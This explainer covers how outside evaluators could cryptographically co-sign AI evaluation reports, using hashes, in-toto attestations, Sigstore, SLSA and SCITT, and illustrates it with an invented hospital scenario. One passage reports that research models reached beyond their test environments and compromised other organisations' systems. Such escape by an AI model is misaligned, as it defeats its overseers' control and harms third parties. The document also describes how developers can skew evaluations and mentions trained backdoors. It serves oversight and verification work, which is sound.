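# Co-signing AI evaluations: how outside evaluators attest to model cards and evaluation reports

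## What it means for an outside evaluator to co-sign an evaluation

Companies that develop AI models usually publish a document about each new model, often including the results of safety tests. In most cases the company ran those tests itself or chose who ran them, and no one else vouches for the results. Co-signing is meant to address this by having an outside evaluator add its own cryptographic signature to the same evidence the developer signed, along with a statement of what the evaluator checked. The technique comes from software distribution, where digital signatures protect programs against tampering. For AI evaluations, it is still mostly a proposal. Outside evaluators such as METR publish reviews of developers' reports, but without a signature that ties each review to one exact report and one exact model.

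In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model solved 12 of 100 tasks in a test of offensive hacking, and that a score of 20 would have triggered stricter safeguards under its own policy. A hospital group is considering connecting the model to its patient records and wants to know who besides the developer vouches for that score. The answer may well be nobody, or a contractor the developer picked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises this problem about AI safety claims in general.

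The hospital cannot easily settle the matter itself either. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that an outsider cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using, or that the test transcript is complete. Holz gives a recent example of this difficulty in *Who checks what AI can do?*. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that no one outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

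### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A model card is a structured document that presents the main facts about a model, such as its purpose, how its developer trained it and how it scored. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* describes model cards as giving an overview "from the author's perspective", which is what worries the hospital. An evaluation report is narrower and more detailed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, defines it as a record of which model someone tested, which test they used, what the result was, and that they ran the test as described. In the hospital's case, the model card might have one line with the figure 12 out of 100, while the report would contain the tasks, settings and scoring rules.

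A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Any change to the input produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. Two people who hold the same hash can therefore be sure they are talking about the same file, even if one of them has never seen it.

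To sign a file digitally, the signer uses software that combines the file's hash with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer also publishes a matching public key, and anyone who has it can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. If a developer signs a report saying that its model solved 12 tasks, and a reseller changes the 12 to an 11, the check fails. The check doesn't test whether the report is accurate, so it would succeed on the developer's original report even if the model had solved 31.

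Models and reports consist of many files, so signers generally sign a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. The person checking recalculates every hash and compares it with the one listed.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about a particular artefact. Its subject is the artefact, identified by its hash, and its predicate is the claim about the artefact. For the hospital, the subject might be the model's files and the predicate "solved 12 of 100 tasks in the hacking test". Software engineers already have a common format for such statements, in-toto, and a set of free signing tools, Sigstore.

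*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works under the standards consortium OASIS Open, recommends reasoning about attestations for AI models using what it calls the claimant model. The producer of an AI model makes signed claims about it, and each consumer decides whom to believe. The consumer first decides whether they trust the identity behind a claim, then checks the signature. If they trust the identity and the signature is valid, they accept the content on the claimant's word. If the claim later proves false, they trust that claimant less.

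CoSAI sorts claims into three kinds. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash, and a provenance claim states that a certain process made the model from certain inputs. A property claim states that the model has some property; CoSAI's example is a benchmark score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". The hospital's 12 out of 100 is a property claim, and at present identity A is the developer. CoSAI also lets any other party add claims about a model's capabilities as separate attestations, so an outside evaluator could attest to a result this way.

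The claimant model works better for some of these claims than for others. A false integrity claim is caught quickly because anyone who has the files can recalculate the hash, but a false test score on a private model may never be caught. The scheme's only penalty is loss of reputation, and for that to happen, someone must be able to detect the false claim. This seems to be the best reason for wanting a second claimant with access to the evidence, and it applies far more to scores than to hashes.

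### The auditor's sense of the word

"Attestation" has a different meaning in accounting. An auditor who attests to a company's accounts examines contracts, bank confirmations and samples of transactions, then gives a professional opinion on whether the company's claims about itself are accurate. No software can check that opinion. Its value depends on how competent the auditor is, how much they saw, and what they stand to lose by being wrong.

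Something similar is developing for AI. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the framework of AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to promote AI auditing. The framework defines four assurance levels, each a stated degree of confidence in an assessor's conclusion, based on the assessor's access and work. AVERI argues that credible audits require deep, secure access to non-public information.

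(There is at least one further usage. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), an attestation is the recorded judgement on a single answer from a model, such as a "fail" for telling someone that the bus is safe during a measles outbreak. Two documents can both promise "attested results" and have almost nothing in common.)

An opinion is necessary because checking files cannot answer the hard questions about an evaluation. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. The scores may be accurate, but people often cite them to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. The hospital's developer might similarly report a truthful 12 out of 100 and then conclude that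 the model "cannot meaningfully assist attackers", although the test gave the model ten minutes per task and no tools. A signature on that report would be valid, and only someone who understands hacking tests would see the problem.

If an opinion has no signature, readers may be unable to tell which report and model it covers. Suppose the evaluator reviews a draft in July and publishes a favourable letter on its website. In August the developer revises the report, drops four awkward tasks and ships a slightly retrained model under the same name. The letter stays online, and the hospital has no way to tell that it concerns a different report and a different model. Tang notes that the "Model 4.5" of today and the "Model 4.5" of tomorrow might be different models. The hospital needs a bound claim, meaning a claim whose reader can determine which system it was about. Hashes supply the first part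 of that, but connecting a hash to the model that actually answers a customer's questions is harder.

A co-signature is a second party's signature on the same evidence, made with that party's own key and accompanied by a statement of what that party vouches for. In the hospital's case, the developer would sign the manifest with the statement that it ran all 100 tasks and the model solved 12. The evaluator would sign the same manifest with a statement such as "We reran 30 of the tasks, read the transcripts of the other 70 and agree with the scoring. We did not check whether the model on sale is the model tested." This covers much less than a general endorsement, but it is much more useful to the hospital, which now knows what it still has to ask.

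### The parties and what they want

The developer wants people to believe its results. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the firms selling AI are prominent in designing evaluations, which serve as marketing, governance tools, and evidence for or against regulation. An outside signature helps with all of these uses. The developer also wants to keep its model and its more dangerous test material confidential, and would prefer a short, broad endorsement to a long, qualified one.

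The evaluator has the opposite preference, because its reputation is at stake. It needs independence and enough access to form a view. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can weaken their conclusions. On independence, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for full editorial control and rules out any payment that depends on the findings. The signatories also ask developers to let evaluators say publicly where they disagree with the company or with one another. This supports using separate statements rather than one shared text, because an evaluator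 with its own predicate can sign the evidence and still dispute the developer's interpretation of it.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

The log operator runs a transparency log, a public record that people can only add to, so that anyone can detect a later removal or alteration. The operator records that a certain key signed a certain statement at a certain time, but does not judge whether a score is right. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a model developer that watches the log will notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. An evaluator could watch for forged endorsements in the same way. Operators mostly want the service to be cheap and simple to run, and Sigstore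 gives both as reasons for redesigning its own log.

The relying party is whoever bases a decision on the attestation. Here it is the hospital, but it could be an insurer, a researcher or a regulator. It wants an answer it can use without repeating the evaluator's work. CoSAI expects consumers to write their requirements as a policy and check each attestation against it, so the hospital might refuse any model whose hacking score carries only the developer's signature. Regulators will soon become relying parties on a larger scale. According to MINT, SB 315, an Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits (audits in the accountant's sense) from 2028 and to publish summaries.

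### What exists at the end of 2026

In a study published in September 2026, Ansari rates how feasible twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use are, based on vendors' documentation as of 22 May 2026. Three of the vendors, AWS Bedrock, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, offered services that run evaluations and report the results without signing them. OpenAI had scheduled its service to shut down on 30 November. Ansari rates plain reporting as deployable now and cryptographically attestable results as "Requires R&D", a label for mechanisms that lack key components and are roughly five to ten years away.

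That estimate concerns tools that customers use to test models, so it does not directly apply to the reports that developers issue about their own models. The long wait is for cryptographic proof that a given test on a given model produced a given result. Signing a results file is far easier. Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google already sign pieces of their models' reasoning, so that their own systems can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Developers and evaluators therefore probably have the cryptography they need to sign a report together, but they lack an agreed format, and perhaps customers who ask for one.

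In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a free software library for signing AI models, built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It said a group within CoSAI would work on extending signing to tamper-proof records "such as model cards and evaluation results". That November, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the public release of CoSAI's paper. The paper suggests that a model card could become an extra field in the signed statement.

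Model signing has caught on to some extent. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signing has been extended to evaluations more slowly. The project description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the same library, still describes signed model card information as a future idea. CoSAI (2026), reviewing its second year, lists the signing paper among its publications but no format for signed model cards or evaluation results. It promises a "maturity model" for the integrity of AI artefacts.

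The closest practice in actual use is on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes an optional field for a token, "Cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation", and a score with a valid token gets a "verified" badge. The token shows only that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular open-source testing tool. Hugging Face (2022) was already adding such tokens to results from its automatic evaluator in December of that year. The present system dates from February 2026, and the company still labels it a work in progress. It puts a second party behind the score, which the hospital does not have, but that party offers no opinion on whether the test was any good or whether the developer's conclusion follows.

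EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* explains how results earn a "verified" mark on Evaluation Cards, a site that collects scores from many sources. The mark means that the results came through the submitting organisation's official account, so a developer can earn it for its own scores on its own model. This helps protect against impostors, but it doesn't show that an outside evaluator has checked the scores.

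In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside organisations tested one of its proprietary models inside a cryptographic "box". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. The pilot was meant to keep the questions secret so that no one could train a later model on them. Secrecy makes a score more trustworthy, but a customer would still need a signed statement from AVERI or the Singapore institute to know what that organisation was willing to vouch for.

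## How software attestations are signed by several parties and checked

Software engineers faced a version of the hospital's problem before AI developers did. A programmer writes a program's source code, a build service turns it into a package, a registry distributes the package, and a security company may scan it. Each knows something that the user can't easily check. In-toto, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gives them a common format for stating what they know in signed attestations.

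SLSA's *Software attestations* describes older code signing as a signature made directly over a file or its hash. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a security framework that uses in-toto's format.) Such a signature doesn't state what the signer meant. If a developer and a virus scanner both sign a file this way, only their keys distinguish the two signatures. An attestation includes an explicit statement of what the signer meant, which matters much more once a second party signs.

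### One attestation, field by field

An in-toto attestation has up to four layers. The predicate holds the claim, the statement ties the claim to a subject, the envelope adds the signature, and a bundle groups several attestations together, according to the specification that in-toto publishes. If the hospital's developer used this format for its hacking score, the fields might look like this:

| Layer | Field | Content in the hospital's case |
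|---|---|---|
| Statement | `_type` | Identifier of the in-toto statement format, version 1 |
| Statement | `subject` | The model's name (optional) and the hash of its manifest |
| Statement | `predicateType` | Identifier of the format that the predicate follows |
| Predicate | `predicate` | The result, the settings and the lists of tasks |
| Envelope | `payload` | The whole statement above, encoded as plain text |
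| Envelope | `payloadType` | A label marking the payload as an in-toto statement |
| Envelope | `signatures` | The developer's signature, with an optional hint about which key made it |

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches an attestation to its subject purely by the hash in the subject field. The attestation therefore still applies if a reseller renames the model, but not if the developer retrains it and keeps the name.

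A subject can carry hashes from several algorithms, and two sets of hashes match if any one hash is the same in both. The specification requires the producer and the consumer to agree on which algorithms are acceptable. Otherwise, an attacker might build a different file with the same hash under a broken algorithm, and software that allowed that algorithm would accept the file even though the SHA-256 hashes differed.

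In-toto's maintainers have vetted predicate formats for common uses and invite proposals for new ones. One existing format, Test Result, seems well suited to evaluations. It has six fields: an overall result (PASSED, WARNED or FAILED), the configuration, a link, and three lists of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed.

The format fits the hacking test badly, because a model that solves a hacking task has "passed" something its developer hopes it will fail. The developer could list 12 tasks as passed and 88 as failed, then set the overall result to PASSED because 12 is below its limit of 20. Someone at the hospital could easily misread that result. The format also has no field for a numerical score, so an evaluation needs its own predicate.

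The envelope follows the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. The signature covers both the statement and the label that gives its type, so nobody can relabel a signed statement as something else. The format's specification, *DSSE Envelope* (2024), warns that software must pass on exactly the bytes whose signature it checked and must not reopen the envelope to fetch the content. Otherwise an attacker might get the software to check one text and use another.

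### Vouching for something another party built

SLSA's Verification Summary predicate comes closer to what an outside evaluator does. A verifier examines an artefact that someone else built, along with the attestations about it, and states whether the artefact meets a policy. People who trust the verifier don't need to see the evidence. SLSA's *Verification summary* gives two reasons why a software producer might want to withhold the evidence. The producer may have to keep a supplier's name confidential, or may have included a security fix that it can't reveal yet. AI developers often have similar reasons for secrecy.

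The summary names the verifier, the artefact, the policy it was checked against and the time of the check. It gives a verdict of PASSED or FAILED and the security level the artefact reached. It can also list the attestations the verifier relied on, each with its hash, and state how many of the artefact's dependencies reached each level.

An AI evaluator could use most of SLSA's verification summary format. The policy would be the review procedure the evaluator followed, and the summary would include a hash of that document so that nobody could weaken it later without detection. The input would be the developer's signed test result. If the developer then dropped four inconvenient tasks and signed a new version, the hash in the evaluator's summary would still match only the old one. SLSA makes the list of inputs optional, but a verifier that provides one must include every attestation it used.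 It would be worth making the list compulsory for AI evaluators.

The verdict is too coarse for an AI evaluation, since PASSED would not show that the evaluator reran 30 tasks and read the transcripts of 70. SLSA permits extra fields and custom result values, so an attestation could include these details, but a customer's software would have to support them.

SLSA also requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, because anyone can type any name into the verifier field. For example, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's. The hospital would likewise need a list of which key or account may sign for which evaluator.

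The security levels in these summaries describe how hard it would be to forge the record of how a program was built. SLSA's *Build* defines them as follows:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built (its provenance). The record may be incomplete or unsigned, and forging it is trivial. It mostly helps to prevent honest mistakes.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the record itself. Forgery now takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. This deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.
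- Level 3 requires a hardened platform that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the steps that the user controls. Forgery then requires a vulnerability that most attackers couldn't exploit.

GitLab's conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* show how a platform can meet SLSA's top level. After a build finishes, GitLab's system writes the record from the source, the code version and the details of the machine. It then signs the record with the platform's identity and stores it, without the project's programmers ever handling the signature.

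Similar levels could apply to evaluations. A developer's results file, written by the team that wants a low score, would be at Level 1 at best. Hugging Face's token for scores that come from its own computing service is more like Level 2. But the levels describe only how trustworthy the record is, so a program at Level 3 can still be full of bugs, and a perfectly recorded evaluation can still use a useless test.

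### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

All of this depends on knowing whose key made a signature. Traditionally, a signer kept one private key for years, which meant guarding it and finding a safe way to give everyone the matching public key. Sigstore's usual method, called keyless signing, still uses keys but discards them almost at once. Suppose an employee of the evaluator wants to sign a statement. According to the account that Sigstore gives in its documentation and the more detailed example in Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this is roughly what happens:

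1. The signing software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. The employee logs in to an account she already has with Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and that company issues a digital token confirming her identity.
3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the employee's identity to the key. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
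4. The software signs the statement, and soon afterwards it destroys the private key.
5. The software sends the statement's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds an entry that anyone can inspect.

The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*. The signature remains useful long after it expires because the evidence shows that the employee signed while the certificate was valid.

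Whoever checks the signature has to know which identity to expect. The hospital's software would check that Fulcio issued the certificate to the evaluator's employee, that the signature matches the statement, that both logs contain the right entries, and that the signing time falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

If all these checks pass, the hospital knows that somebody who could log in to that account signed that statement at that time. It doesn't know whether the account had been stolen, whether the employee had permission to sign, or whether the content is any good. Sigstore calls its guarantees "useful but relatively minimal" and leaves each user to decide whom to trust.

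With this method, signers don't have to guard a key, but they do have to trust an identity provider. That is usually a good trade for a volunteer programmer, but it may be awkward for an AI evaluator. If the evaluator reviews a Google model and signs through a Google account, the company under review also vouches for the reviewer's identity. Google would risk a great deal by abusing this, and the public logs would contain evidence of the abuse. Still, an evaluator would probably do better to use an unrelated provider or keep a long-lived key of its own.

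### Signing model files

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) applies the same tools to AI models. The AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the format in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, the signer makes a manifest of all the model's files and signs the manifest as a whole. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged. Signers can use Sigstore's keyless method, a company's existing certificates or a plain key.

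The OMS format mostly addresses the size of AI models. CoSAI points out that a computer can hash the files in parallel, and that people who download only some of the files can check just those. For extremely large files, the signer can hash portions separately. A single root hash can then represent the whole model in other documents, so an outside evaluator can put this short value in the subject field of its own attestation. An OMS signature is an ordinary in-toto attestation. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, its subjects are a list of file paths and hashes, and it is wrapped in a DSSE envelope.

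Software registries have gone furthest in adopting signed attestations. Sigstore lists Homebrew (May 2024), the Python registry PyPI (November 2024) and the Java registry Maven Central (January 2025) as users of its signed attestations. For AI models, the main example is still NVIDIA's NGC catalogue.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company signs each version of a model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, which displays a "Signed" badge. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's own certificate instead of a Sigstore identity. NVIDIA tells them to download this certificate from NGC too, so an attacker who took over the catalogue might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

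One of NVIDIA's screenshots shows the badge on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The signature establishes that these are the files NVIDIA published. It doesn't show how Meta trained the model or how well anyone tested it, and NVIDIA doesn't suggest that it does. In CoSAI's terms, it is an integrity claim, the kind that least needs a second party.

### Ways for several parties to sign

The simplest way to add an evaluator would be to put two signatures in one DSSE envelope, which *DSSE Envelope* treats as equivalent to two envelopes with one signature each. Both parties then sign the same statement. That works well when two managers approve a software release, but an evaluator that reran only 30 tasks shouldn't sign the developer's statement about running all 100. The signatures are also independent, so if somebody removed the evaluator's signature, the developer's would still pass every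 check.

Sigstore doesn't allow this method anyway. A Sigstore bundle is a file that combines signed content with the material needed to check it, such as the certificate and the log entry. The definition in Sigstore's *package v1* requires a DSSE envelope in a bundle to have exactly one signature, and checking software must reject any other number. The stated reasons are that one signature keeps the checking rules simple and that a bundle currently has room for only one set of checking material. Because OMS uses Sigstore bundles, an OMS signature file can't hold an evaluator's signature next to the developer's, so two parties who want to use these tools must produce two bundles.

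(The word "bundle" causes some confusion here. An in-toto bundle is a plain list of attestations, and in-toto allows each one to have a different key, subject and predicate. It could therefore hold the developer's statement and the evaluator's together. An evaluation bundle is different again, being the package of evidence itself.)

#### Separate attestations on one subject

With two bundles, each party signs its own statement, and the shared hash shows that both statements concern the same thing. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the developer's signature shouldn't also cover the other attestations. The proposal is issue 586 in sigstore/model-transparency, the repository for the model-signing library.

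Attestations accumulate over a model's life, as people scan it, audit it or discover problems. Some projects collect them in one growing file. If the developer's signature covered the hash of that file, the next attestation would change the hash and invalidate the signature on the whole model. ralphbean therefore prefers to keep attestations independent, so that anyone can add one later. ralphbean's companion issue, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows a model from training to Hugging Face and on to a corporate user, and suggests ways to store the attestations at each stage.

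A similar problem has come up with container images (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The *OCI Storage Encoding Format* from Tekton, an open-source build system, describes an older layout that keeps all of an image's attestations in one manifest, whose hash changes whenever an attestation is added. A newer standard stores each attestation as a separate item that points to the image.

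This arrangement would suit outside evaluators, who could publish their statements six months after a model's release without asking the developer to change anything.

The drawback is that attestations can go missing. According to the issue, a user may want to know if somebody has removed one that was present at signing. ralphbean answers that users can write a policy requiring certain attestations from certain signers. This works well for favourable statements, because if the hospital requires an evaluator's approval, deleting the approval only causes the hospital to reject the model. It doesn't help with unfavourable ones. If an evaluator signs a statement that the hacking score is far too low, and the developer leaves it out of the model's repository, the hospital won't know to ask for it. A transparency log would help only if somebody searched it for statements about that model.

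The issue presents one contributor's position and is labeled as a question in the repository. Still, the one-signature rule for Sigstore bundles is consistent with that position.

#### Countersignatures

A countersignature covers an earlier signature, either alone or together with the original content. In its timestamp documentation, Sigstore recommends signing a signature to show that it existed at a certain time. An evaluator could do the same to show that the developer had already committed to its report.

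Like traditional code signing, a bare countersignature doesn't state what the signer vouches for. A notary who witnesses a contract checks who signed it, not whether the deal is wise, but readers might assume that an evaluator's countersignature means much more. It is probably better for the evaluator to write its own statement and include the hash of the developer's signed attestation, as SLSA's Verification Summary does in its list of inputs. This links the two documents just as a countersignature would, and also lets the evaluator explain what it did.

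#### Thresholds

A threshold is a rule that at least k of n named parties must sign a statement before anyone accepts it. Sigstore uses one to protect its most important keys, which it distributes through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering software updates securely. Sigstore describes an arrangement with five root keys, three of which must sign before new top-level keys can take effect, so a thief who stole two root keys could not replace the top-level keys. The holders live in different places, work for different organisations and keep their keys offline.

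In in-toto, a project's owner writes a layout, a document that lists the build steps, the keys allowed to sign for each step and the number of signatures required (the threshold). If two people must sign for a step, both must report the same input and output files. The checking function in in-toto's *Metadata Model* counts unique public keys, so one person can't meet the threshold by signing twice with the same key. Secure-systems-lab's *package dsse*, a software library, has similar support for DSSE, and its checker takes the threshold as a setting.

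A hospital could require signatures from two of four named evaluators, but it would have to choose the list carefully. Under a rule of "any two of three" in which one key belongs to the developer, the developer would need only one friendly contractor to meet it. Requiring the developer's signature and counting the evaluators separately would be safer. Even then, the software only counts keys and can't detect whether two evaluators share an owner or copied each other's work. Evaluators also tend to make different statements about the same model, so the hospital would have to decide which statements count as agreement.

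A threshold can also be enforced mathematically, with several people jointly producing a single signature. IETF's *Threshold Signatures in Elliptic Curves* (2021), an early draft, notes that such a signature doesn't reveal how the signers made it, whereas several ordinary signatures show who took part. That is a disadvantage for co-signing, because the hospital wants to know who vouched for the score. A threshold signature could be useful inside an evaluator, which might require two staff members to approve anything that carries the organisation's name.

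### Receipts and third-party assessors

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has designed an architecture that is more general than Sigstore's single log service. It is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Someone signs a statement about an artefact and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The signer attaches the receipt to the statement, and a relying party can then check both without contacting the log.

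The admission rules could be useful for AI evaluations. A regulator might run a service that accepts statements only from evaluators it has approved. A receipt from that service would then show that the regulator had approved the evaluator, but not that it agreed with the evaluator's findings.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The accompanying interface, which lets different companies' software exchange statements and receipts, was not quite finished that summer. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed RFC 9943 as a "Proposed Standard" and the interface as still with the editors. The architecture covers only statements with a single issuer, so an evaluator and a developer would register two statements and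 receive two receipts, much as they would produce two bundles with Sigstore.

CycloneDX, a standard for listing the components of a piece of software in a bill of materials, handles outside assessors more directly. Version 1.6 added a section for attestations, and it uses the word more as accountants do than in-toto does. Each assessor's entry names the organisation and has a yes-or-no field for whether it is a third party. The assessor can link each requirement to claims and evidence, then give one score for how well the product conforms and another for its own confidence in that judgement, with written reasons for each.

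CycloneDX can also record counter-claims and counter-evidence, which would suit an evaluator that accepts the developer's logs but disputes the developer's conclusion. It supports several signatures side by side, as well as chains in which a later signature covers the earlier ones. As specified, it has more of what an evaluation co-signature needs than the Test Result predicate does. But the third-party field is only a declaration, so a contractor owned by the developer could still declare itself a third party.

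### A gate that refuses unsigned models

Signatures have no effect unless someone checks them. CoSAI advises organisations to check a model's signature right after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it, because someone could tamper with the files in between.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate for models entering a trusted system. The gate checks a model's file format, verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto attestations, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons.

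In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. Nobody has signed its release claims, and its file format lets hidden code run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so someone can repackage it in a safer format or provide a signature. If an optional test run shows the model trying to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it. Quarantine is a sensible middle option while so many models arrive unsigned, because people might soon switch off a gate that blocked them all.

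Tan and colleagues present their work as a position paper and haven't yet measured how well the gate works. They plan to record how much the gate slows deployment and how often it stops harmless models. They also accept that scanning files can't reliably reveal a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only in response to a trigger.

Test results play a small part in the proposal. The gate requires a summary of minimal checks, with hashes, but has no rule about who must have run them. The hospital could add a rule requiring signed results from a hacking test of the exact model it is installing, both from the developer and from one of three evaluators it has approved. The rule would list the account or key expected for each signer. This works only if the hospital runs the model on its own computers, because if it uses the model through the developer's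 website, it has no files to hash.

### Stolen keys, revocation and dates

If a thief copies a private key that is valid for five years, they can sign whatever they like until someone notices. The owner then has to revoke the key and make sure that everyone who might rely on it finds out. Sigstore's *Security model* argues that revoking keys this way doesn't scale well. Long-lived certificates create extra work even when nothing goes wrong, because the owner has to sign everything again before the certificates expire.

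Short-lived certificates avoid much of this, but a thief can steal the evaluator's login instead. According to Sigstore, someone who controls the account can sign anything that people trust the account to sign. The main defence is that the certificate appears in a public log, where the evaluator can find it. That works only if the evaluator monitors the log, and the harm may happen before anyone reacts. Sigstore recommends protecting accounts with a second login factor, such as a physical security key, but cannot check whether a signer has done so.

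If someone steals an evaluator's signing key, the evaluator has to separate its own signatures from the thief's. TUF lets the people in charge mark a key as compromised from a given time, so earlier signatures remain valid. This could save a lot of work for an evaluator that has signed forty reports. But it depends on reliable signature dates, because otherwise the thief could backdate a forgery.

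Sigstore's log used to supply those dates, but its *Security model* acknowledges that a log's operator could fake a time fairly easily over a short period. The redesigned log, Rekor v2, no longer supplies timestamps, and signing software must now get them from a separate timestamp authority. Rekor v2 also has stronger protection against tampering. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 signing*, the log starts afresh each year, freezes the old entries, and has built-in witnessing, in which other parties confirm that entries have only been added.

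A further limitation for evaluations is that these dates show when someone signed, which may be long after the test. A developer could test a model in March, retrain it in June and sign the March results in August, and every timestamp would be correct.

Revoking a key is also the wrong remedy when an evaluator needs to correct a result. Suppose it discovers in October that its scoring program miscounted, and the model actually solved 21 tasks. Nobody has stolen the key, and the July signature will still pass every check. The evaluator can sign a correction, but the hospital's software has to be designed to look for one, and SLSA's Verification Summary has no field for withdrawing an earlier verdict. A format for co-signed evaluations would need such a field, because evaluators will make mistakes.

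People may rely on a signature for many years, so signers also need a way to switch algorithms. If someone finds a serious weakness in an algorithm, attackers may be able to forge signatures that pass every check. In 2025 Sigstore set out a plan to let people sign with newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers (Sigstore, *Cosign v3 is now available*).

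## What an evaluation bundle contains and how two parties sign it

Signing tools accept any files, so the value of a co-signature depends partly on what the developer puts in the package. If the hospital's developer signed a single page that read "12 out of 100", an evaluator could co-sign it, but the hospital would not know what the test involved. A good bundle lets someone who had no part in the test work out what the score means.

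### What a reader needs to interpret a score

A score can mean little on its own. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. One was 63.7 and the other 48.8, and a signature on either would have been valid. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses, the programs that put the questions to the model, collect the answers and score them.

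The table below lists what a bundle for the hospital's hacking test should contain. The details in the middle column are fictional.

| Item | In the hospital's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Name, version and hash of the model's files | Readers apply the score to a different version |
| Test set and version | 100 tasks, version 1.3 | The developer can swap in easier or harder tasks |
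| Harness and commit | The harness's name and the exact saved version of its code | Two harnesses give two scores |
| Prompts | All the text the model received with each task | A poor prompt makes a capable model look weak |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, output limit of 4,000 tokens | The limit may cut answers off too early |
| Tools and limits | No tools, ten minutes per task | Readers assume the test was closer to a real attack |
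| Attempts | One per task | Readers can't tell one try from the best of ten |
| Raw transcripts | 100 files | Nobody can check the scoring |
| Scoring code | The program that compares answers with the solutions | A bug may reject correct answers |
| Exclusions | None (otherwise a list, with reasons) | Awkward tasks disappear |
| Report | The document the developer publishes | The conclusions may go further than the test did |
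| Evaluator's access | What the evaluator could see and run, and for how long | A quick read looks the same as a full rerun |

(Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. Tokens are words or parts of words.)

The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If a model solves a task one time in ten, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer that wants a low hacking score might allow only one attempt, even though a real attacker can keep trying.

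The software around the model also affects the score, especially for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs for running agents, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Opus model and lowered that of another. The bundle therefore has to identify both the model and the program.

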